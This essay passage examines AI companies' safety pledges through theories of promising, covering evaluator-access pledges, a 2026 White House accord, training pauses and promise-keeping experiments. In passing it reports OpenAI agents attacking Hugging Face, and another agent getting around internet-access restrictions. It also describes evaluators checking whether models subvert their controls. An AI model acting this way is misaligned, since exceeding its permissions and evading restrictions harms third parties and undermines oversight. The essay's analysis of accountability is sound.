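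Critics object that most promises are made by one party alone. Nora undertakes something, and Tom only accepts. Gilbert can reply that accepting does commit Tom to a little. If he took a taxi on Friday without telling Nora, she could complain when she arrived at his empty house, but she could hardly complain if the plan had been hers alone.

Release is harder to explain, because neither party is supposed to be able to end a joint commitment alone, yet Tom can release Nora whenever he likes and she cannot release herself. Gilbert's defenders can say that the plan itself gives Tom this power, since people can jointly agree that one of them may end their commitment. But then Tom's special authority explains why the promise works as it does, as Owens and Hart already said. The joint commitment account is more convincing for agreements in which everyone has something to do, so the best test of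 it is the pledges AI companies made in response to each other.

### Pledges to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's pledge did not depend on any other company's, so the two companies could not both keep their word by waiting for each other, and once Anthropic acted, OpenAI had something to match.

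This was probably not a joint commitment. Nothing suggests that Anthropic needed OpenAI's agreement to change its plans, or that Altman thought he needed Anthropic's. They seem to have made separate pledges, one of which took its content from the other. Worries about antitrust law may explain their caution. If the pledges were separate, Gilbert's account does not give Amodei standing to rebuke Altman for falling short. The people Altman gave his word to would be the ones with a complaint.

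Within about a month, Anthropic had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

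Other evaluators get less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have given way on this with METR, and their arrangement comes close to what Amodei pledged.

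OpenAI announced signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside its models.

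The evaluators' access is narrower than an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She compared this to being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no established standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen these relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

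OpenAI also gave the evaluators some protections. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

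Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning the earlier, stronger pledge. His worry is reasonable, because keeping one promise does not fulfil another. Nora does not keep her promise of a lift by joining an office scheme that hands out bus timetables, even if she also promised to join the scheme.

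It is too early to say that OpenAI has broken its promise. Altman seems to have set no deadline, OpenAI calls this a first phase, and a company may need a trial before it gives outsiders access to its most sensitive systems. But Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a developer can offer more, and OpenAI's pledge to match a competitor commits it to meeting that competitor's standard. If OpenAI's later phases do not come much closer to that standard, it will have broken its promise.

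### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and several others attended but did not sign.

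Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text at length. Each company undertakes to do the following:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
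4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee all this.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it. These undertakings don't depend on what rivals do, so they avoid the problem of two companies waiting for each other. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. A company therefore chooses who examines it and helps to decide what they examine. OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies this undertaking even if it falls short of Altman's pledge.

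The accord originally had no timetable, which would have made it hard to tell when a company had broken it. On 3 December officials and company representatives agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outside evaluators before the 3 December meeting.

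### What "morally binding" adds

The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he also praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing". *Media Monitor* was summarising a Newsweek commentary that mocked the idea and argued that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms.

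A promise can be morally binding even if no court would enforce it, as Nora's promise to Tom is. Newsweek's objection is about whether the companies will do what they owe, which is a separate question from whether they owe it. Other laws also still apply to the companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November California sued OpenAI over what the state called a loss of control, citing the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

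Defenders of the normative power account would say that the companies created any obligation they have by signing a statement that they were committed, and that Trump could not bind them by declaring them bound. His remark is still evidence of uptake, because it shows that he took them to be giving their word.

On Scanlon's expectation account, the important passage is the one about the accord's purpose, where the signatories wrote that the four layers would give the companies, their customers and the public confidence in the technology. This openly offers people an assurance, as Principle F requires, although readers who share Newsweek's doubts may not have accepted it. Any signatory who thought "morally binding" overstated the commitment also had a reason to correct the president quickly. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, which is milder but hardly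 a correction.

On the reliance account, the signatories owe more the longer officials and legislators put off binding rules because the companies have agreed to police themselves. If a company then abandons its controls, the public will have lost the protection that those rules would have given.

The phrase "morally binding" matters most on the practice account. A company would find it hard to claim that everyone knows its pledge follows looser rules than a personal promise when its chief executive signed the document beside a president who was calling it morally binding. The signatories took the credit that goes with a solemn promise, so fairness requires them to follow the rules of promising.

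Gilbert's account fits the accord better than it fits any other pledge by AI companies. The executives signed one document together, called it a joint commitment and agreed to keep meeting. If they were jointly committed, Musk could demand that OpenAI appoint its auditor, OpenAI could demand the same of xAI, and none of them could withdraw alone. But the signatories also wrote that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, so the accord could also be read as six parallel promises.

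The two readings differ on who could release the companies. If each company made its promise to the government, the current administration or a later one could release it. If the commitment was joint, all the parties would have to agree to end it. Trump may be one of the parties because he also signed, but only the companies undertook to do anything, so he was arguably just a witness. In that case the six companies could release each other at one of their regular meetings, and customers and the public would have no say. The joint commitment account explains well why a signatory can't leave alone, but it doesn't explain well why they can't all leave together. Anyone who thinks that leaving together would wrong the public needs one of the other accounts.

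### The pauses of 2026

Some AI companies did pause parts of their work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI also paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools, after another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access.

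The companies made these decisions themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several AI companies had signed a public statement in July urging Washington to support an international effort to make slowing down possible, but had not asked any company to slow down immediately. Wildeford told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with the support of a third party.

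It is also doubtful that any pledge required the pauses. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pledge in February, and its remaining commitment applied only if it had a significant lead. The White House accord came after the pauses began and does not commit companies to stop training. In Seoul in 2024 the companies had agreed not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits, but they set those limits themselves.

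OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the strongest candidate. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI pledged to halt further development if a model reached the level it calls Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. If Astra had already reached that level in early August, the framework may have required at least part of the pause. If it had not, OpenAI stopped before it had to, which is to its credit but is not keeping a promise.

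A company that pauses without having pledged to can usually resume without breaking its word. But when OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. This statement is a new pledge, and OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met.

The pauses also weaken one defence of competitor clauses, companies' common argument that they cannot stop while their rivals continue. OpenAI held back its largest planned run without waiting for anyone to join it. But its pause lasted only weeks, and Karnofsky feared that Anthropic's old pledge might require one lasting years.

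## Laboratory experiments on why people keep promises

While philosophers ask why promises are binding, economists and psychologists have used laboratory experiments to study why people keep promises that nobody can enforce, even when they would benefit from breaking them. The answer matters for safety pledges because courts would enforce few of them, so a company's staff have to want to keep them.

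Suppose Nora promises to drive Tom to the airport and does so although she would rather stay at home. She may keep her promise because she would feel guilty about disappointing him, or simply because she said she would. A promise usually raises the promisee's expectations, so the two motives tend to occur together, and researchers needed clever experiments to separate them.

### Guilt at letting others down

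For *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg had 460 students in California play a game once, in pairs. One student, the recipient, decided whether to enter a partnership. If he stayed out, both got $5. If he entered, the other student, the decider, could either keep $14 and leave him nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave him $12 unless it came up one. Rolling cost the decider $4, and a recipient who ended up with nothing could not tell whether she had kept the $14 or rolled a one.

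When nobody could send messages, 44% of deciders rolled, compared with 67% when deciders could first write to the recipient. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, messages from deciders raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Messages from recipients to deciders did not raise it. Of the deciders who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but did not.

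Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expect. If the decider thinks the recipient puts the chance of her rolling at *t*, she thinks he expects 10*t* dollars, because the die pays him $10 on average. If she doesn't roll, she disappoints him by that amount. If each dollar of disappointment feels to her like losing *g* dollars, she rolls when 10*gt* is greater than the $4 she would save. Suppose *g* is 0.5. If she thinks he puts the chance at 50%, her guilt would feel like losing $2.50, so she keeps the $4. If she thinks her promise has raised his estimate to 90%, it would feel like losing $4.50, so she rolls.

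To test this, the researchers asked deciders what they thought the recipients expected. In every version of the game, deciders who rolled gave higher answers than those who did not. In the $5 version with messages from deciders, the average was 73% for those who rolled and 45% for those who did not.

But the link might run the other way, because a decider who already plans to roll may assume that others expect it. Deciders also chose whether to promise, and honest people may promise more readily. Students might also have behaved well because the experimenters were watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, which hides each player's choices from the experimenters too. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

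### A promise made by somebody else

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, varied the promise while leaving expectations almost unchanged. His experiment, with 192 students in Jena, Germany, used the same payoffs in euros but had no option to stay out. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and most students promised to roll if they became the decider. The computer then chose one student in each pair as the decider and, in half the pairs, replaced the recipient with a stranger from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the stranger's earlier messages, so they could see whether somebody else had promised the stranger a roll. Recipients did not know whether they had been switched, so they had no reason to expect less.

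The table covers only deciders who had promised to roll. The estimate is the decider's guess at how strongly the recipient expected her to roll, from 0 (certain she would not) to 1 (certain she would).

| Whom the decider faced | Her estimate of his expectation | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person she had promised | 0.80 | 227 of 309 (73%) |
| A stranger to whom somebody else had promised | 0.76 | 129 of 238 (54%) |
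| A stranger with no promise | 0.62 | 29 of 56 (52%) |

Deciders were 19 percentage points more likely to roll for the person they had promised than for a stranger holding somebody else's promise. The estimates in those two rows differ by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. In Vanberg's regression of behaviour on the estimates, a rise from 0 to 1 goes with a rise of 43 points in the rate of rolling. A difference of 0.04 would then account for 0.04 × 43, or less than 2, of the 19 points. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the regression has the same problem of people who mean to roll and assume that others expect it.

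The bottom two rows support the same conclusion. The deciders knew that strangers who had received a promise from someone else expected noticeably more than strangers who had received none, but they treated the two groups almost alike.

Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, whatever others expect. This counts against the idea that people feel guilty about disappointing any expectation, no matter who raised it. It does not count against Scanlon's expectation account, because his Principle F covers only expectations that the promisor deliberately created, and a decider facing a stranger had not created the stranger's expectations. The result fits the normative power account equally well, since the stranger never gained any authority over what the decider did.

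Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2023), in *Promises and partner-switch*, object that this experiment tested informal agreements, not one-sided promises. The students in Jena had exchanged promises before either knew who would be the decider, which is more like Gilbert's joint decisions than Nora's offer. If the objection is right, the result is better evidence about the Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed together in September 2026, than about a policy that one company publishes by itself.

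### Expectations when the promise stays in place

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, suspected that expectations matter, but only to someone who has made a promise. Their 280 students in Los Angeles again played for up to $14. A decider could send a message, and the recipient then chose whether to take part. A random device determined whether the decider could pay the recipient anything. A reliable device allowed payment five times in six, and an unreliable one only once in six. Both players knew which device they had, but only the decider knew whether it had allowed payment.

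The researchers asked deciders what they would pay if they could. Those who had promised something gave the recipient an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among deciders who had sent no message or only small talk, the difference between the two devices was not statistically significant.

Recipients' expectations had a real but small effect on payments. Deciders who had promised thought that recipients expected $7.18 on average with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. Expectations were therefore $5.90 lower with the unreliable device, but payments were only 60 cents lower, or about ten cents for each dollar. Deciders who had promised also gave $2.16 more than those who had not, although some of that difference probably reflects differences between people who make promises and people who don't.

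This result is hard to apply to Scanlon. The device changed how much money recipients expected, but it had much less effect on their belief that the decider would pay if she could, which is the kind of expectation Scanlon's account is about. Tom can trust Nora even if he doubts that the car will work. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the Profligate Pal, whose friends doubt that he will keep his word, not that he is able to.

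### Do people keep promises that others have relied on?

Stone and Stremitzer (2020), in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*, tested the motive that corresponds to the reliance account. They recruited 210 students at two Californian universities and analysed the 165 who said they had fully understood the game. In most sessions, students could promise to cooperate before learning their roles. The recipient then chose how much to invest, from $0 to $6. The decider could either keep $15 or cooperate by taking $12 and giving the recipient about the same. Investing $1 paid off slightly if the decider cooperated. Any money beyond the first dollar was wasted, and the recipient lost the whole investment if the decider did not cooperate.

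A recipient whom the decider let down lost $6 if he had invested nothing and $11 if he had invested $6. Deciders said in advance what they would do at each level of investment. Where no penalty applied, 41% said they would cooperate with a recipient who had invested nothing and 49% with one who had invested $6. The rise is only weakly significant and comes from seven independent groups of students. But recipients seem to have expected it, because 23% invested more than was profitable, apparently to make the decider feel she could not back out.

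In another version, a decider who broke her promise had to compensate the recipient, but only if he had invested at least $1. Among deciders who had promised, 93% cooperated under this rule, compared with 48% without it. If the recipient invested nothing, however, only 25% of those who had promised under the rule said they would cooperate, compared with 47% where no such rule existed. Stone and Stremitzer suggest that deciders may have thought his failure to secure compensation released them from their promise.

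### Where the results agree and clash

In all four experiments, many people kept promises that they could have broken without harming their reputation. The pattern also holds outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* describes two field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one, 63% of those who had promised to return at least €2 of €4 did so, while only 22% of a control group, who chose whether to return money without being asked for a promise, returned any.

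Vanberg found that expectations had no effect of their own, while Ederer and Stremitzer found a small one. These results are compatible if expectations affect only people who made the promise themselves, as Ederer and Stremitzer propose. The results of Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, fit this explanation less well. They found that people care about the promise itself, about expectations even where no promise had raised them, and still more about expectations that a promise had raised. However, their subjects judged imaginary situations, in which it is easy to be considerate. Beswick (2016), in *Harvard Law School's Private Law Workshop*, describes an earlier presentation of this work, with some 780 subjects, in which a promise and the other person's reliance on it each mattered and their effects added up.

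Who writes the promise may matter too. Deciders who wrote their own promises kept them 79% of the time in California and 73% in Jena. In Stone and Stremitzer's experiment, those who sent a ready-made message beginning "I promise" kept their word only 48% of the time when no penalty applied. The games differ, so this comparison is loose, but Ederer and Stremitzer mention an earlier experiment in which ready-made promises had only small effects. People may feel more bound by words they chose than by words somebody else drafted for them, as many corporate statements are.

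### What moves people and what binds them

These experiments don't settle which account of promising is true. In Jena, 27% of the deciders who had made a promise and whose partner had not changed took the €14 anyway. They may still have been obliged to keep their promise. People can also feel guilty about things they were entitled to do.

A further problem, which Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge in a footnote, is that a philosopher might call guilt a secondary motive, because people feel it when they already believe they have done something wrong. If Nora would feel guilty about disappointing Tom because she thinks she owes him the lift, her guilt cannot explain why she owes it.

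*A Practical Theory of Promising* (2016), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, defends a closer connection. It holds that a promise transfers a right to a future action, that the transfer depends on a social norm, and that the same norm explains why people are motivated to keep promises. It counts this explanation as evidence for the theory. The argument gives some support to accounts that rest on a social practice, since the practice would not exist if nobody cared about keeping promises. It is a weaker objection to Owens, who can accept any pattern of motives, because on his account Tom has authority over the drive whether or not Nora cares about it.

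### From students to staff

The students gave up three or four dollars or euros in a game with an anonymous partner, minutes after promising. At an AI company, a board would decide whether to pause, years after the company made the pledge, and the pause might cost billions. None of these researchers tested a company, or a promise that the promisor could revise. The students in Los Angeles could write whatever they liked, and none made a conditional promise. Charness and Dufwenberg, like Vanberg, counted statements of intent as promises, so their experiments can't show whether "we intend" moves people less than "we commit", a difference that matters to Anthropic's Roadmap.

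Some findings could plausibly carry over to employees. Stone and Stremitzer argue that people who make promises on a company's behalf may feel morally bound by them, while the company bears the cost of keeping them. Employees might then be more willing to keep a pledge than a student in an experiment who is spending her own money. They add that this doesn't hold if the company's incentives pass the cost on to its staff. Many employees of AI companies own shares, so an expensive pause would cost them money.

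The results from Jena suggest that people feel more bound by assurances they gave themselves than by assurances from others. An Anthropic researcher who personally told a friend that the company would pause may feel bound to argue for a pause inside the company. A manager hired two years later may know that outsiders are counting on the pledge and still feel little obligation, as the deciders did towards strangers who had received somebody else's promise. On Pettit's view of group agents, the company is equally bound in both cases, so a company that wants to keep its pledges would do well to have new staff endorse them in their own words. This inference is tentative, because the deciders in Jena did not belong to any group that had made the promise.

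People who have relied on a pledge may also have some influence over the staff. Ederer and Stremitzer advise promisees to remind promisors of what they expect. In the dispute over Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky remarked that he had seen few specific cases of reliance. A researcher could supply one by writing to the company about a job she turned down because of its pledge, and the laboratory evidence suggests that her letter would make the staff slightly more likely to keep the pledge.

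The side effect of the compensation rule may be a warning for legislators. California now requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, but not with what their executives say in interviews or tell investors privately. If staff reacted as the students did, they might take assurances outside the framework less seriously than before. The students rarely faced this situation, because recipients could bring a promise under the rule by investing, and only 4% of those who had received one invested nothing. People outside an AI company usually have no such easy way to bring an assurance under the law.

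## To whom the pledges are owed

The students in Jena kept their word more often to the partner they had promised than to a stranger. AI companies have made pledges to presidents, investors, recruits and the public, and what they owe someone depends partly on which of these groups the person belongs to. The table compares eight pledges. Its last two columns assume that the company promised something, which people dispute in several cases.

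| Pledge | Whom the company addressed | Who had asked for the assurance | Evidence that anyone relied on it | Who could release the company | What it owes on changing course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment, 2023 | The public, and researchers it hoped to hire | Apparently nobody | Researchers joined, but nobody has shown that the 20% was the reason | Recruits who joined because of it, each for themselves | The missing computing power, and an account of how it counts |
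| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind, 2023 | Anyone who read the policy | The British government had called for such policies | Staff planned work around it; critics mention careers but name no one | Readers who accepted it, each for themselves; nobody for the public | Notice and reasons; on the strictest reading, the pause itself |
| Washington commitments, 2023 | The Biden administration, perhaps for the public | The administration | Little, since officials still wanted new laws | The current administration | A request for release, and safety reports until then |
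| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments, perhaps for the public | Both governments | A little: Britain cited them when asked about mandatory rules | Both governments together | Published reasons, and another effective way to manage the risk |
| Anthropic: staying behind the frontier, reported from its early years | A few investors and acquaintances, in private | Nobody has recorded this | Investments, if the assurance came first | Each person who received it | A conversation with each of them beforehand |
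| OpenAI: remaining a nonprofit, 2015–2017 | Musk and other donors | Musk, in 2017 | Musk's donations, most or all of them before he asked | Each donor, for what it promised that donor | Continued charitable use of the gifts |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: access for outside evaluators, 2026 | The public | Unclear | None so far | Nobody in particular | An explanation, and access as close as possible to what it pledged |
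| White House accord, 2026 | Trump, customers, the public and perhaps the other signatories | Probably the administration | Too early to say | The administration, or all the signatories together | Notice to the others, and equivalent controls |

When a party asked a company directly for an assurance, it is fairly clear that the party can release the company, because it can say that it no longer wants the assurance. It is much less clear who can release a company that volunteered a pledge to the world.

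### A promise to nobody in particular

Suppose Nora pins a note to her village noticeboard promising never to drive past the school faster than 20 miles an hour. Nobody asked her to. Some villagers read the note, most don't, and many of the children are too young to read.

On the expectation account, Nora owes her slow driving only to villagers who read the note and wanted the assurance. On the reliance account, she owes it only to people who planned around it, such as parents who now let their children walk to school alone. Gilbert's joint commitment requires other people to declare themselves ready too, and nobody has. The practice account handles this case best, because the rules of promising might treat a signed public notice as a promise regardless of who has read it. But Nora would then owe her slow driving to everyone who keeps up the practice, and the children outside the school would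 have no special claim to it.

Owens's version of the normative power account has a different difficulty. On his view a promise gives someone authority over what Nora does, but the village has 500 people. If each of them has this authority separately, one villager can hold Nora to her note even if the other 499 would rather she kept the traffic moving. If they have it together, they need a way to decide together, such as a village meeting. The people an AI company addresses on its website live all over the world and have no way to do this. Even if nearly everyone had agreed with Anthropic in 2026 that its pledge to pause had become harmful, nobody could have released the company on everyone's behalf.

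If philosophers dropped the requirement that the promisee accept, people would lose protection from promises they don't want. Passi imagines a boss who promises a subordinate that he will have sex with her if she changes her mind. She needs to be able to reject the promise itself. A safety pledge can also be unwelcome, for instance to a patient who hopes a more powerful model will help find a cure. But a strict requirement excludes people who can't accept anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nick Leonard's objection that small children and people with severe cognitive limitations cannot rely on a promise, although most of us think we should keep our promises to them. Small children are also among the people safety pledges are meant to protect.

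### Promisees who come later

Hallie Liberto has studied promises whose promisees are late, absent or not yet specified. According to the Encyclopedia, she argues that uptake has a "backward reach", so a promise can bind before the promisee accepts it. Suppose a university promises in March to pay the fees of whoever comes top in the June exam. In April nobody knows who that will be, but the university would already do wrong if it spent the money on something else. When Priya comes top and accepts, her acceptance counts from March, when the university made the promise.

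Liberto's idea helps with people who learned of a pledge late, such as an engineer who first read Anthropic's 2023 policy in 2025. It is harder to extend to the whole public. The exam picks out one winner, who will hear about her prize and can then accept or refuse it. No similar process picks out members of the public, and most of them haven't heard of the pledges and will never accept or refuse them.

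It is also unclear whether someone can accept a pledge after the company has withdrawn it. A child born in 2024 might learn at twenty that Anthropic once pledged to pause. If she can still accept the pledge then, a company can never fully withdraw one. If she can't, the company escapes its obligation to her by withdrawing the pledge before she is old enough to understand it.

### Accepting on someone else's behalf

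*Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises* (Albrecht, 2018) addresses the puzzle that people feel bound by promises they make at a graveside, although the dead cannot accept them. Albrecht argues that the promisor can accept as a proxy for the promisee, but only if the promisor is already responsible for that person in some way. Parents who promise their baby a good education accept the promise for her, just as they would accept a gift of money for her.

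Albrecht has in mind the responsibility a parent has for a child's moral and personal development. An AI company may be responsible for the effects of its products, but nobody has given it that kind of responsibility for the public. A proxy who can accept a promise can presumably also waive it, so a company that acted as the public's proxy could release itself from its own pledges. Parents have this power too, but they usually love their children, while a company would save money by using it.

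A government is a better proxy, though Albrecht doesn't take the idea this far. One could say that British officials, who had called for scaling policies in 2023, accepted Anthropic's pledge to pause on behalf of the British people. But a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would also endanger people in Brazil, whose government took no part, and people not yet born, for whom no government clearly speaks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a more suitable purpose, but the company's founders and employees, acting together, can apparently overrule it.

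### Gaining from a promise to someone else

If Nora promises Tom that she will drive his grandmother to the airport, the grandmother is a third-party beneficiary, someone who gains from a promise made to another person. Courts sometimes let such people sue. In *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), Holly lent Fox $300, and Fox promised Holly that he would pay the money to Lawrence, to whom Holly owed the same amount. Fox did not pay, and New York's highest court let Lawrence sue him.

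However, the two parties can generally change or cancel the benefit, according to *Third-Party Rights*, a chapter of an American law textbook. They lose this power if the beneficiary has sued, has lost something by relying on the promise, or has agreed to it at the request of one of them. The chapter adds that members of the public are generally only incidental beneficiaries of government contracts, so they may gain from a contract but cannot enforce it.

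*H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928) shows how harsh this rule can be. A water company had contracted with a city to supply water to the city's fire hydrants. When a fire spread towards a warehouse, the company did not provide enough water, and the warehouse burned down. The owner sued and lost. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the company had made its promise to the city, and that the benefit to individual residents was incidental.

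The White House commitments of 2023 have a similar structure, with the government as promisee and the public as beneficiary. A moral critic need not follow Cardozo, since Tom's grandmother surely has a complaint of her own if Nora never comes. The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell has a theory that would explain her complaint. According to a review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, he holds that a broken promise can wrong people who had no right to what was promised. Someone who is promised love, for example, cannot demand it but may still have a moral complaint if it never comes. Similarly, Tom's grandmother could not insist on the lift if Tom cancelled it, and a citizen could not insist on a safety report if the government waived it, but either might be wronged if the promisor failed to perform without being released.

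Cornell's view that you can wrong someone without violating their rights is controversial. Molina writes in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell* that Cornell counts Cardozo and Owens among those who hold that wronging someone always violates their rights.

Pledges that a company publishes by itself raise a further problem, because a promise can have a beneficiary only if it also has a promisee. Anthropic's employees might be the promisees, if the company promised them a pause that would protect everyone. But the employees could then release the company from the promise without asking anyone outside it.

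### Pledges as oaths

Some philosophers think that certain solemn commitments have no promisee. *Promising's Neglected Siblings* (Fruh, 2019) argues that oaths and vows create moral obligations, as promises do, but have a different structure. Liberman, in *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, explains why the Hippocratic Oath is hard to see as a promise. A new doctor has no patients yet to whom she could make it. Her future patients cannot accept it, and it binds her whether or not they approve. Liberman also thinks that saying the medical profession accepts the oath stretches the concept of a promise.

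A pledge to pause shares most of these features. It would protect people who will never deal with the company, some of whom might not want the protection. On this view Nora's note on the noticeboard is a public vow to drive slowly, and it doesn't matter who has read it.

But companies publish pledges largely so that people will believe them. OpenAI made its 20% pledge as part of a recruitment drive, and the signatories of the White House accord wrote that their controls would give customers and the public confidence. Scanlon's own account of oaths allows for an audience. In a passage the Encyclopedia quotes, he describes a person who says "I swear to you by" something she values greatly, such as God or the memory of a loved one. She claims to be as sincere as she is devoted to that thing, so using it to support an insincere claim would demean it. A company that invokes the safety of humanity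 to support a pledge it doesn't mean to keep misleads its listeners and similarly demeans the cause.

Fruh thinks that oaths are a challenge for Scanlon's theory and that a normative power account will handle them better. Whether it does depends on the version. Raz defines the power broadly enough that someone can create a duty without giving anyone else authority over it. On Owens's version, somebody has to receive that authority. According to the Encyclopedia, James Taylor objects that such views cannot explain promises to people who are dead or absent.

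Liberman defines a vow as a resolution without excuses. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month may accept a glass of champagne to avoid offending her friend's mother, but she may not if she has made a vow. Because circumstances change, Liberman thinks it is rational to make a vow only if it depends on a role that the person can leave. A county clerk who has vowed to uphold the law, but whose conscience forbids her to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, should resign. The vow would then stop binding her, just as a rule against cycling on the pavement stops applying to a cyclist who moves onto the road.

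Anthropic might try to escape its pledge to pause in the same way, but it is unclear which role the pledge went with. If the role was developing the most powerful models, Anthropic could escape only by giving up that work, which would be a larger sacrifice than a pause. If the role was being a developer that would pause even if others did not, Anthropic could leave it by announcing a new strategy. Liberman warns against defining roles so conveniently. A couple who agree to an open marriage have changed the kind of marriage they are in. But someone who vowed always to support his wife, and then lets his parents criticise her cooking, can't claim to have become a husband who supports his wife in everything except cooking. By this standard Anthropic would struggle to show that it had left a role, because it still presents itself as a company devoted to developing AI responsibly.

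Anthropic's defenders could use another of Liberman's examples. Greta, a member of a religious order, has vowed to stay silent but shouts to warn a monk that a heavy stone planter is about to fall on him. Liberman suggests that she may not have broken her vow, because its point was discipline and a warning is not undisciplined. A company that pledged to pause for the sake of safety might likewise keep to the spirit of its pledge by carrying on, if a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. The cases differ, though, because Greta can see the planter moving, while Anthropic wrote that the danger it described had not yet arisen.

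Liberman also discusses the biblical Jephthah, who vows to sacrifice whoever first comes out of his house to meet him, and is met by his daughter. She calls the vow irrational because he should have realised this might happen. If pausing alone was always likely to make the world less safe, Anthropic should have seen this in 2023. The original pledge would then look careless, but it could still harm the people who believed it.

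### Complaint, forgiveness and repair

If a public pledge is an oath, a company can do wrong by abandoning it without wronging anyone in particular. Another review on Jotwell distinguishes these two uses of the word "wrong". Setting a table wrong by misplacing the forks is different from wronging a person.

Anyone could then criticise the company, but nobody would have a special right to complain. Liberman goes further and argues that breaking a vow is mainly a failure of rationality. In her example, a student who privately vows to finish her exams and then quits may be weak-willed but has done nothing immoral. If she and a friend had promised each other to carry on, she would have wronged the friend. But Liberman accepts moral criticism when a vow has moral content or when breaking it has morally relevant consequences, as when a soldier endangers comrades by abandoning an oath of obedience.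 A pledge to prevent catastrophes has moral content, and breaking it could endanger people, so a company that drops one can't defend itself by saying it was only inconsistent.

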